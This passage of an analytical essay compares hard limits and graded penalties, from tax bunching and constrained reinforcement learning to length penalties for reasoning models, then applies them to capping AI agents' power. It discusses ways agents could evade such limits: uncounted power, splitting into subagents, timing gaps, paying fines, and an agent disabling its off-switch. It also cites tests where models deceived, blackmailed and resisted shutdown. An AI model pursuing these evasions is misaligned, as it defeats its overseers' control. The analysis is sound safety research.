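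Their paper is still a rough draft. Most of its citations and several numbers in its abstract are blank. One table lists GPT-4o-mini as the source of the laboratory results, and another lists GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Language models plausibly make fewer errors than people on a task this simple, but the exact percentages may be wrong.

### A model playing a taxpayer

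DeBacker and Ghenis also asked models to imagine being a taxpayer, such as a 35-year-old software engineer earning $95,000, whose tax rate on further income was about to rise from 22% to 27%. The model chose one of five options for how the taxpayer's taxable income would change, from a fall of 10% or more to a rise of 10% or more.

GPT-4o chose "about the same" 80.5% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini 3.1%. The average elasticity was 0.36 for GPT-4o and 1.28 for GPT-4o-mini. Estimates for real taxpayers are often between 0.25 and 0.40, so DeBacker and Ghenis conclude that GPT-4o had picked up realistic behaviour from its training data, including optimization frictions.

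The frictions may come from the answer options, because "about the same" covered any change of up to 2%. The engineer would keep 73 cents of each additional dollar instead of 78, or 6.4% less. With an elasticity of 0.25 and no frictions, her income would fall by 1.6%, and "about the same" would be the right answer. The next option down counted as a fall of 6%, which implies an elasticity of about 0.9. GPT-4o's average of 0.36 is therefore a mixture of many zeros and some very large responses.

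In this survey, models predicted a person's behaviour, whereas in the task with the notch they made the choice themselves. A model that predicts an engineer will ignore a tax change might still respond to the same change when its own score depends on it. Anyone who tests AI agents at a cutoff needs to make clear whether they are asking for a prediction or a choice.

### Simulated taxpayers that learn

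An older line of research trained artificial taxpayers from scratch. In 2020, researchers at the software company Salesforce released the first version of the AI Economist, a simulated economy whose agents learn by reinforcement. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) describes the published version.

Each simulation has four or ten agents, which move around a grid, collect wood and stone, trade with each other and earn coins by building houses. They differ in skill, so one agent might earn 10 coins for a house and another 30. An agent's score rises with its after-tax coins and falls with the labour it does. A simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each, and a separate AI system, the planner, can change the tax rates every year.

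The tax has seven brackets, with kinks between them and no notches. High-earning agents learned to earn a lot in some years and little in others, which lowered their total tax. Nobody had programmed this strategy. The agents couldn't hide income, so they shifted real work between years.

This saves tax only where the rate falls as income rises. On average, the planner's schedules had their highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and some of their lowest between 160 and 510. The table uses simplified rates of 50% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on all other income. It compares an agent that earns 160 coins in each of two years with one that earns 40 in the first year and 280 in the second.

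| Tax schedule | Total tax on 160 + 160 | Total tax on 40 + 280 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% between 40 and 160, 10% elsewhere | 128 | 80 |
| 10% up to 160, 50% above | 32 | 80 |

Alternating lowers the tax under the first schedule because the agent passes through the high-rate bracket once instead of twice. Under the second, where the rate only rises, alternating more than doubles the tax. Zheng and colleagues found the same difference in their simulations, where agents didn't alternate under a schedule modelled on US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

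It is harder to tell whether the agents bunched at kinks. In one scenario, the planner's taxes led to at least 64% more incomes between 204 and 510 coins than other tax systems did, and 92% fewer above 510. Some agents may have been stopping just below 510, but counts for whole brackets don't show whether incomes were clustered at the edge or spread evenly. Building a house earned up to 30 coins at once, so even a perfect optimizer would often have missed the edge by several coins.

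Zheng and colleagues also tested a much simpler economy, where 100 agents each chose only how much to work. The agents' scores had almost the same form as utility in the standard bunching model. The planner learned tax rates close to those derived from economic theory. This suggests the agents responded to tax rates roughly as the theory assumes, but it isn't a direct test of how they behaved at kinks.

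In the larger economy, a tax rate could affect agents who never paid it. When the tax rate on income between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who earned far less than 204 coins. If AI agents trade with each other, a cutoff could therefore change the behaviour of all of them, making the counterfactual distribution hard to estimate.

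The taxpayers in *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) are language models. Up to 100 workers, all played by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, choose to work anywhere from 0 to 100 hours a week. Each has a skill level and a life story based on US census data, which supplies the spread of incomes that a bunching study needs. The simulator gives the workers written feedback on their last change, for example that working less made them worse off, and they adjust without training in the usual sense. After a tax change, they settled down within about 120 steps.

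This tax also has only kinks, and the main results again count workers by bracket, without reporting any bunching at the edges. But one version of the simulation has a hidden notch, because its workers have opinions about tax and lose a fixed amount of utility when they are dissatisfied. In one example, an entrepreneur is satisfied as long as she keeps at least 65% of her next dollar. If she earns slightly more and enters a bracket where she keeps less than that, her tax bill hardly changes, but her utility drops by the fixed amount.

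Theory predicts bunching just below such a bracket, for the same reason that American pensioners bunch below an earnings limit they mistake for a notch. Karten and colleagues find that entrepreneurs become dissatisfied above 50 hours a week, when extra work takes them into higher brackets, but don't report whether the entrepreneurs then stop at 50 hours.

### Training a system to stay under a limit

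Developers can also build a limit into the training itself. In constrained reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn as much reward as it can while keeping some cost, such as energy use or damage, below a limit. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the problem like this:

maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

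Here π is the policy, meaning the system's rule for choosing actions. J is the total reward the policy can expect, J_C is the total cost it can expect, and d is the limit. The usual method replaces the limit with a price, λ, for each unit of cost:

maximise over π and minimise over λ ≥ 0: J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price, which tends to rise when the cost is above the limit and fall when it is below. The price is a Lagrange multiplier, like the shadow price in the tax example, but training finds it, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. Andam and colleagues show that the more common approach, a penalty with a fixed weight, amounts to keeping this price constant.

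A limit binds if the system could earn more reward by exceeding it. The best policy is then to operate exactly at the limit, as the tax model predicts for people facing a hard limit.

But this limit applies only to the expected cost, which is an average over many runs. A policy whose cost is 2 in half its runs and 10 in the rest meets a limit of 6, even though the runs at 10 exceed it. The limit is therefore weaker than a hard limit, which no run may exceed. The costs of individual runs also might not bunch at 6.

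### Why training can swing around the limit

Finding the right penalty can be difficult. Suppose c is the quantity being limited, and a system gains 10c − c²/2 from it. With a penalty of λ per unit, the system chooses c = 10 − λ. The limit is 6, so the right penalty is 4 per unit. The training program starts the penalty at zero. After each round, it raises the penalty if c was over the limit and lowers it if c was under, by the difference multiplied by a step size.

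| Round | Cost with step size 0.5 | Cost with step size 1.5 | Cost with step size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 10 |

With the smallest step, the cost falls gradually towards the limit but stays above it. With the middle step, it swings from side to side and then settles. With the largest, it swings between 2 and 10 forever.

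In real training, the policy also takes time to adapt. The price keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so by the time the cost reaches 6, the price may already be too high, and the cost keeps falling. Similarly, people using a shower that responds slowly may keep turning up the heat until the water is scalding.

The swings are worst when every unit used brings the same reward. Suppose each unit is worth 4, and the system can use up to 10 units but the limit is 6. It uses all 10 if the penalty per unit is below 4 and none if the penalty is above 4. Its average use may be near 6, but it almost never uses 6. A penalty with a steep enough kink at the limit would hold the system at exactly 6, as a kink held the taxpayer at 100.

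Rawat (2026) warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning can also end with a poor policy without any sign that something has gone wrong. Zheng and colleagues had to guard against this in the AI Economist. Agents earn little at the start of training because they haven't learned to work well, so if they also face the full cost of labour and high taxes, they may learn to do nothing. The researchers therefore phased in the labour costs first and then the taxes.

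A trained system may stop well short of a limit because it never learned how to get closer, even if it would gain by doing so.

### A sharp limit or a ramp

The best evidence on sharp and graded penalties in training comes from attempts to control the length of what language models write. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers cap the length of this reasoning, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), to save computing power.

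In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1. By default, the program cut off any answer that reached the maximum length and penalized the model for it. They argue that this confuses training, because sound reasoning can get a bad score just for being long.

They first told the program to ignore answers that it had cut off. Later they added a ramp, which changes the score by

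- 0, if the answer has up to 16,384 tokens
- (16,384 − length) / 4,096, if it has between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if it would go beyond 20,480

The ramp is a kink because the penalty starts from zero at 16,384 tokens and rises steadily. A correct answer with 18,432 tokens, halfway up the ramp, scores 0.5 instead of 1. On the ramp, another 100 tokens lower the score by 0.024 points. A correct answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, so the extra tokens are worthwhile if they raise the chance of being right by more than about 1.2 percentage points.

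The next table shows the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, as the researchers added changes one at a time.

| Training method | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting method | 30 |
| + ignore answers that were cut off | 36 |
| + allow larger increases in the probability of unlikely words | 38 |
| + ramp | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
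| + skip questions where all attempts score the same | 50 |

Removing the sudden penalty for cut-off answers raised the score by 6 points. Adding the ramp later raised it by 3 points, about one extra problem on a 30-problem exam. Punishing cut-off answers therefore did harm in this setting, and the ramp helped a little more. But because the penalty was already gone when the ramp was added, the results don't show how the two compare when everything else is the same.

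Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) defend the sudden penalty in *DLER*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, which originally wrote about 13,000 tokens on a typical AIME problem, and gave a score of zero to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. Models trained with such a penalty usually lose accuracy, but the researchers attribute the loss to the training method rather than the penalty.

In the usual method, the model makes 16 attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 are too long, they all score zero and there is nothing to reinforce. At first, this happened on nearly half of the questions. A tight limit also made the training signal noisier. By one measure, its variance was 0.40 with a limit of 4,000 tokens and 0.29 with one of 16,000.

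Liu and colleagues made three corrections. They adjusted for the spread of scores across a whole batch of questions instead of within each group of 16 attempts. They allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely words, because some of these, like "Wait" and "Alternatively", often begin a new line of reasoning. They also skipped questions where every attempt scored the same. The last two corrections also appear in *DAPO*.

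With these corrections, the model's answers became much shorter and slightly more accurate:

| Test | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6 | 94.2 | 3,999 | 1,634 |
| AIME 2024 | 55.4 | 55.6 | 13,241 | 3,230 |
| AMC | 82.9 | 84.4 | 7,461 | 2,512 |
| Minerva | 49.8 | 53.9 | 5,199 | 2,058 |
| Olympiad | 58.2 | 60.5 | 8,837 | 2,592 |

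With a stronger model and a limit of 6,000 tokens, however, the AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu and colleagues suspect their training questions were too easy for that model.

They also tried several other penalties with the corrected method, including one that changes gradually with the distance from the target length. None was clearly better than the sudden penalty, because the ones that made answers more accurate also made them longer, and the ones that made answers shorter also made them less accurate. The sudden penalty also needed the least computation, because the program could stop writing as soon as an answer reached the limit.

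The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues added their ramp before they started skipping uninformative questions, the change that brought their largest gain. The ramp might not have helped if they had started skipping those questions first. Liu and colleagues compared penalty shapes more directly and found that the shape mattered less than the training method.

### Half the limit, or all of it

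In theory, a model trained with a sudden penalty at a length limit should write as much as helps it get the answer right, up to that limit, because length isn't penalized before then. But in one of Liu and colleagues' runs, which skipped no questions, the average answer length stalled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Late in training, the model got every attempt right on nearly 40% of the questions. These were mostly easy questions with short answers, and Liu and colleagues think the model learned to keep all its answers short.

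When training skipped such questions, the average length first dropped and then climbed back towards the limit. The limit and the reward for each answer were the same in both runs, so the difference came from the training method. The better optimizer moved closer to the cutoff, as the theory predicts.

An average can't show bunching, though. An average of 3,000 tokens could come from many answers of just under 4,000 and some short ones, or from answers spread evenly around 3,000. Neither paper reports how many answers ended just below the limit, although anyone with the training records could count them. The tests would also need questions of varying difficulty, since a model that can solve a problem in 500 tokens doesn't need to go near 4,000.

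The models kept giving shorter answers after the length penalty ended. When Liu and colleagues tested the finished models with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the larger one averaged only 3,230 on AIME, less than a quarter of what it had used before training. A model may therefore stay below a cutoff that no longer exists, and its behaviour at a new limit in a prompt may partly reflect limits from its training.

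## What does the evidence predict for hard limits and graded penalties on AI power?

A hard limit that no agent can break should cap every AI agent's power at the same level, however much the agent would gain from more. A graded penalty should restrain agents that gain little from power but let those that gain a lot go much further. Either rule gives agents a reason to get power in forms that the rule doesn't count.

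All three predictions are inferences from tax theory, from the behaviour of people and companies at cutoffs, and from a few experiments with AI systems. Of those experiments, only some in small grid worlds, described below, measured anything close to power.

### Ceilings on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring the agency of AI systems and setting legal ceilings on it. They divide agency into three parts: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it can get without a human, and how persistently it pursues a goal when something goes wrong. Agency differs from power, since a very persistent agent with no money or network access can't do much. But a less persistent agent would probably acquire less power.

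Boddy and Joseph would measure agency with probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from the activity inside a neural network. One probe would estimate the system's persistence, for example, and another would identify the direction in which to push the network's activity to change that persistence. A control program would keep adjusting the activity until the estimate matched a target between −1 and 1. Earlier researchers used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender and education. Boddy and Joseph say their own version still needs testing.

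Regulators could then set low ceilings for sensitive uses and an absolute ceiling for all systems, like a threshold for nuclear material. Boddy and Joseph also suggest a graded version, in which insurers charge higher premiums for systems with more agency.

Both the ceiling and the premium would fall on developers, so the evidence about companies applies fairly directly. If systems with more agency sell better, developers will probably build systems that score just under the ceiling, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. Boddy and Joseph argue that probes are harder to fool than tests of a system's outputs. That helps against a deceptive AI system, but a developer controls the training and could keep adjusting a model until the probe gave a low reading.

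### Penalties on impact and ability

Other proposals put the penalty into the AI's own goal. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, would have an AI maximise

U = u − μR

where u is its success at its task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. One way to define R starts with a list of millions or billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The AI estimates how likely each combination of facts, V, would be if it had been switched on (X) and if it hadn't (¬X). Its impact is the largest difference:

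R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much trouble. Without a maximum, a large enough gain could justify any impact. If the AI can gain at most B, it will never accept a penalty μR above B, so R never exceeds B/μ.

R is also meant to have no upper bound, but the formula above doesn't satisfy this, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The penalty can therefore never exceed μ, and an AI with more than μ to gain would accept it.

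Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, come closer to penalising power itself. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an agent for changing what it is able to do. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could achieve each of them. For an action a in situation s, the formulas are

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

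score(s, a) = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The scale is the sum of the Qᵢ after doing nothing, which keeps the penalty comparable from one situation to another.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that is about to be shut down can gain a lot of ability by disabling its off-switch. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, and the full method achieved the best outcome in all five. In one world, the agent could complete its task only by disabling the switch, and a version of the method that penalised only losses did disable it.

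A graded penalty can stop an agent from gaining ability, at least in a world with five possible actions and a task worth 1 point.

### Three agents and two rules

An invented example shows how the two rules treat different agents. Each unit of power, such as a rented computer or a copy of the agent, is worth 1 to a weakly motivated agent, 5 to a moderately motivated one and 50 to a strongly motivated one. There are 1,000 units available, and without any rule each agent would take them all.

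A hard limit of 20 units puts all three agents at 20. Suppose the rule is instead a penalty of 0.05p², where p is the number of units an agent holds. One more unit then adds about 0.1p to the penalty, so an agent stops when 0.1p equals its gain from the next unit. The three agents stop at 10, 50 and 500 units.

Whether these amounts are safe depends on where the danger begins:

| | Weak (gains 1) | Moderate (gains 5) | Strong (gains 50) |
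|---|---|---|---|
| Power under the hard limit | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Power under the penalty | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| **If danger begins at 15** | | | |
| Excess under the hard limit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Excess under the penalty | 0 | 35 | 485 |
| **If danger begins at 100** | | | |
| Excess under the hard limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess under the penalty | 0 | 0 | 400 |

If danger begins at 15, the hard limit is too high, and all three agents go past the danger point, including the weak one, which the penalty would have kept safe. They exceed it by only 5 units, though, while the penalty lets the strong agent exceed it by 485. If the sixteenth unit is already catastrophic, the hard limit is the worse rule, because it allows three breaches instead of two.

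If danger begins at 100, the hard limit is safe but wasteful, because the strong agent gains 1,000 from 20 units when it could safely have gained 5,000 from 100. The penalty lets the moderate agent make good use of 50 units, but it still doesn't keep the strong agent within the safe range.

Correcting the limit also takes less information than correcting the penalty. If the designer learns that danger begins at 15, she can lower the limit to 15, and all three agents will be safe. To hold the strong agent at 15 with a penalty, she has to know both where the danger begins and that the agent gains 50 per unit. She then has to raise the coefficient from 0.05 to about 1.67, which leaves the weak agent with 0.3 units.

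### When an agent can pay to cross

A hard limit may not stop every agent in practice. Suppose the only penalty for having more than 20 units is a fine of 10,000. The weak agent would gain 980 by going from 20 units to all 1,000, and the moderate agent would gain 4,900. Both gains are less than the fine, so both agents stay at 20. The strong agent would gain 49,000, so it pays the fine and takes all 1,000 units.

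The strong agent crosses the limit only if it can get more than 220 units, because the fine cancels out the value of 200 extra units. In a test environment with 200 units, all three agents would stop at 20 and the rule would appear to work perfectly. The same strong agent would break the rule in an environment with more than 220 units, even though its goals had not changed. A test of a limit is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it later has access to much more.

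Criminal law has the same problem, since a thief who faces the maximum sentence for a small theft has no reason to avoid a large one. *Marginal Deterrence at Work* finds that sentences rise with the severity of the crime, based on 50 years of data on US prisoners. This finding doesn't show how much crime the graded penalties prevent.

### Will agents settle at the limit?

A capable agent should settle at or just below a hard limit if it gains from more power, knows where the limit is and can control the measured quantity. Nvidia's chips were 1–2% below the export limits. Language models that read about a tax notch usually stayed on the cheaper side of it.

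Systems that are still learning are much less precise. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) is a set of tasks in which simulated robots earn rewards under a cost limit. When eight training methods designed to respect the limit were each tested on five of the tasks, the cost ended up within 10% of the limit in only four of the 40 combinations. It was more than 10% above the limit in 14 and more than 10% below it in 22.

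Some robots stayed far below the limit because they had barely learned the task. In one task, where a four-legged robot had to press buttons, none of the eight methods earned more than 6% of the reward earned by a robot trained without a limit. In another task, a robot that stayed close to zero, far below the limit, earned as much reward as one right at the limit, so robots may have had little to gain from getting closer to it.

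The main objection to this prediction is that an agent can stop short of a limit for reasons unrelated to the penalty. It may leave a margin because it doesn't know exactly where the limit is, or it may have learned to keep well away from limits in general. In the experiments on answer length, one model stopped at half the limit because of how its developers trained it.

Confidence should therefore be high for a capable agent that meets the three conditions, and low for a system in the middle of training.

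### Is the position of the limit more important than the penalty?

If no agent can break the limit, its position is nearly all that matters, since no agent ever incurs the penalty. With a fine, the size matters only when it crosses certain thresholds. In the example, the weak and moderate agents stay at 20 and the strong agent takes everything under any fine between 4,900 and 49,000. But lowering the limit from 20 to 15 moves both of the agents that obey it. Cooter expected this pattern from sanctions.

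But the strong agent is the most dangerous of the three, and whether it stays within the limit depends on the size of the fine. In Pakistan, too, more taxpayers moved down to the cutoff when the notch was larger. Confidence in this prediction should be high for a limit that can't be broken, but only moderate for one that an agent can cross by paying a fine.

Designers may also find it easier to choose a limit than the size of a penalty. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients, the largest about a million times the smallest. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they stated the 70% target and let the training program adjust the penalty, 15 of 20 settings reached it. A finer search might have found a coefficient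 that brought the average close to 70%, but each attempt requires another training run.

A rule that states a level is also harder to weaken quietly. If a developer raises a limit from 20 copies to 40, anyone who reads the rule can see the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient may have the same effect but look like routine tuning.

A hard limit has another advantage, which is that it doesn't depend on the scale. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the goals she could achieve:

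W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

V(g) is the probability that a person achieves goal g if she pursues it, and ζ is a number above 1 that gives more weight to reliable options. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of 1,024 goals she picks has 10 bits of power. With 2,048 such goals, she has 11.

Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase human power by this measure, but a designer could also use it to limit an AI agent's power. A limit of 1,024 goals is the same rule as a limit of 10 bits, but the effect of a graded penalty depends on the scale. Going from 1,024 goals to 2,048 quadruples a penalty on the square of the number of goals, but raises a penalty on the square of the bits by only 21%. Anyone who proposes a graded penalty on power therefore has to justify the scale as well as the coefficient.

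None of this helps a designer who doesn't know where the danger begins. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that if a problem has no clear threshold, a hard constraint may impose a sharper cutoff than the problem warrants. Power may have no clear threshold, since if 21 copies of an agent would be a catastrophe, 19 are unlikely to be harmless.

### Power that the rule doesn't count

The best-supported prediction is that agents will seek forms of power that the measure doesn't count. French firms under-reported staff, Chinese firms relabelled office costs as research, and Japanese groups split their companies. Simulated taxpayers in the AI Economist shifted income between years.

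A graded penalty doesn't remove the temptation to gain uncounted units. In the three-agent example, an uncounted unit is worth 50 to the strong agent whether it is at a hard limit of 20 or has stopped at 500 under the penalty, because the agent keeps all its existing units and adds another without penalty. For the same reason, an uncounted unit is worth 5 to the moderate agent and 1 to the weak agent under both rules.

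Splitting can also get around both rules. If the strong agent can start nine subagents with the same goal, and the rule treats each one separately, the ten of them can hold 200 units in total under the hard limit and 5,000 under the penalty. Splitting a fixed number of units lowers the total penalty even when every subagent is penalized. One agent with 500 units incurs a penalty of 12,500, while ten agents with 50 units each incur a total of 1,250.

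Attainable utility preservation has a related gap. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews an argument that an agent can avoid a penalty on gaining ability by building a subagent. The penalty measures how an action changes what the agent itself can do, so it doesn't count the power of a subagent that acts independently. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect. Building a subagent doesn't avoid a penalty on losing ability, because the agent still loses whatever the subagent takes away.

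Armstrong and Levinstein's list of facts avoids this problem. If a subagent takes over the Shanghai stock exchange, the closing numbers change no matter who did it. But the AI estimates its impact with its own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel warn that it would have an incentive to distort that model until its impact looked small. A limit on rented computers doesn't have this weakness if the company that rents them out counts them.

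Even counting AI agents can be hard. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that offers to speed up somebody's home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents, one of which may have broken into a neighbour's network. Arbel and colleagues ask whether this is one agent, 18 or several dozen. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can already direct up to 100 subagents.

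Arbel and colleagues argue that legal penalties can't deter an AI agent unless they target a stable unit with consistent goals. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable people, that would hold the money and computing power its agents use. The company would have to approve each of its actions with a digital certificate.

A limit on power could then apply to the company's account instead of to each agent, so starting more copies wouldn't raise the limit. An owner might still set up several companies, as the Japanese groups did, but officials could add up everything the same person owns. Officials would miss an agent that got computing without going through any company.

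Agents can also take advantage of timing. A limit of 20 computers at any moment allows an agent to use 20 for a year, which is as much computing as 240 for a month. In the off-switch world, the simplest version of Turner and colleagues' penalty compared each action only with doing nothing for one step. An agent that did nothing could still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now seemed to gain just one extra step of activity. Staying on indefinitely was worth 250, but the penalty for disabling the switch was only 1 before scaling, and the agent disabled it.

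A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone. Naiff and Goel point out that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects, which is much easier in a 20-step game than in the real world.

Limits or penalties on measured power will very likely lead AI agents to seek some power that the measure doesn't count, because this kind of shift appears in so many settings and requires only that uncounted power be useful and easy to get. The size of the shift is much harder to predict, since even the Chinese firms did not manipulate their sales figures. An agent that had learned to follow a rule's purpose as well as its wording might not look for gaps at all.

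### Do strong motives defeat a graded penalty?

In the three-agent example, the strong agent takes 50 times as much power as the weak one because it gains 50 times as much from each unit. The exact ratio depends on the formula, but under any penalty that is the same for all agents, those that gain more from power will take more of it.

The designer could start with a very heavy penalty, under which the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent becomes useful. Turner and colleagues suggest this could work for their method. When the penalty weight λ was above 1 in their experiments, an agent never finished a task that ended the episode, because the penalty for ending it was larger than the reward. Some low values led to side effects, and values in between worked.

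Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no value of μ at which the AI is both useful and safe. A designer could lower μ a million times without any effect, and the next step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. A constant charge per unit has this problem in the three-agent example, where the strong agent takes nothing at a charge of 51 and all 1,000 units at 49. The penalty of 0.05p² avoids the jump because its rate rises with power, so halving the coefficient only doubles the agent's power.

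Limiting what an agent can gain is a better remedy. Suppose the strong agent's task is complete once it has gained 1,000, and further gains are worth nothing to it. It then stops at 20 units, where the penalty is only 20. Even if it needed more units to finish, it would never go past about 141, where the penalty would cancel the whole gain. The cap would also make the 10,000 fine an effective deterrent, because no agent would accept that fine for a gain of 1,000.

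But the cap has to be in the goal the agent actually pursues. Arbel and colleagues note that developers don't write an AI system's goals directly. The system generalises from examples and rewards, and may learn a goal its developers didn't intend. A model that earned at most one point per task in training might still have learned that more is always better.

So we should be highly confident that a fixed graded penalty restrains weakly motivated agents more than strongly motivated ones. We have much less evidence about how strongly motivated real AI agents are.

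### How much do AI agents gain from power?

The gains of 1, 5 and 50 are invented, and some philosophers doubt that AI agents would seek power to a dangerous degree. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that this doesn't mean agents will pursue it whatever the consequences. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take catastrophic risk seriously, but also say that whether extra resources are worth seeking depends on the system and its constraints.

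Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained that its goal was to reduce suffering. He concludes that such models understand instructions too well to pursue a badly stated goal to a harmful extreme.

What a model says in a chat is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent when power would help it. Boddy and Joseph cite tests in which models deceived people, attempted blackmail and resisted being shut down. Those tests show that a model's stated values aren't enough to predict whether it would seek unlimited power, though they don't show that it would.

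If Thorstad is right, most agents resemble the weak agent, or stop wanting more power well before any limit. A gentle penalty would then be enough, and few agents would bunch at a hard limit because few would reach it. The case for a hard limit is that some agents may resemble the strong agent, and nobody can tell in advance which.

### Where AI agents differ from taxpayers

Copies of one model are much more alike than taxpayers, whose differing mistakes and preferences partly average out. If 10,000 copies of the strong agent face the fine of 10,000 under the same conditions, either all of them pay it or none do. A regulator who saw every copy comply would learn little more than from seeing one comply. Weitzman's result that prices work better with many independent polluters doesn't apply here because the copies aren't independent.

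Copies can also be dangerous together even if each obeys its own rule. Ten thousand agents, each at a limit of 20 units, hold 200,000 units between them. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that many low-impact AIs could together have a large impact. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but call this a patch for one problem rather than a general solution.

Power may also bring increasing returns, which the standard tax model rules out. Suppose an agent gains 0.1p² from p units of power. At 10 units, it gains 10, the same as the weak agent. A penalty of 0.05p² always cancels half the gain, so the agent takes all 1,000 units. If the designer triples the coefficient, the agent takes none. Changing the coefficient can't make the agent stop at 20 units, but a hard limit can.

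This is the most serious weakness of a gentle graded penalty, because an agent with accelerating gains looks harmless at first. There is little direct evidence on how common such gains are for AI agents. An agent that answers customers' emails probably has little use for a thousandth computer, but one that is trying to train a better version of itself might find it very useful.

A training penalty also differs from a tax because it stops applying once the model is finished, while a taxpayer faces the tax every year. The finished model has only the habits it learned while the penalty applied. Those habits might be stricter than the penalty, as when models kept writing short answers after the length limit was gone, or they might fail in situations that never came up in training. Ramirez and colleagues note that a model that satisfies a constraint on its training data may still violate it on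 new data, and that penalties have the same problem.

An AI system can also do the reverse and turn a rule into a penalty. *OptArgus* (2026) lists errors that language models make when they translate a problem into a mathematical program for a computer to solve. In one example, the stock in a chemical tank must never fall below a safety line, but the faulty program only penalizes falling below it. If the penalty is too small, the cheapest plan lets the stock fall below the line. An agent that plans its own work this way could treat a limit on its computing as a penalty to be weighed against other goals, even if its developers meant the limit to be absolute.

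Finally, the theory assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest score, but many AI systems don't. Heitzig and Potham recommend against building such agents, because pushing any measure to its extreme is risky. They prefer "soft" maximisation, which picks better options more often but sometimes picks worse ones. Under the graded penalty, soft maximisers would be spread around 10, 50 and 500 units.

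At a hard limit, the harm from an agent's occasional bad choices depends on whether something outside the agent enforces the limit. If the limit is twenty computers and the cloud provider refuses to rent out another, those choices do no harm. If the limit is only an instruction, an agent that ignores it once in every thousand decisions will break it about ten times in ten thousand. Under the graded penalty, an agent that takes one unit too many loses almost nothing and can give the unit back. The inconsistency of current models is therefore a reason to enforce hard limits from outside. It also makes predictions of exact bunching less reliable for limits that exist only in a prompt.
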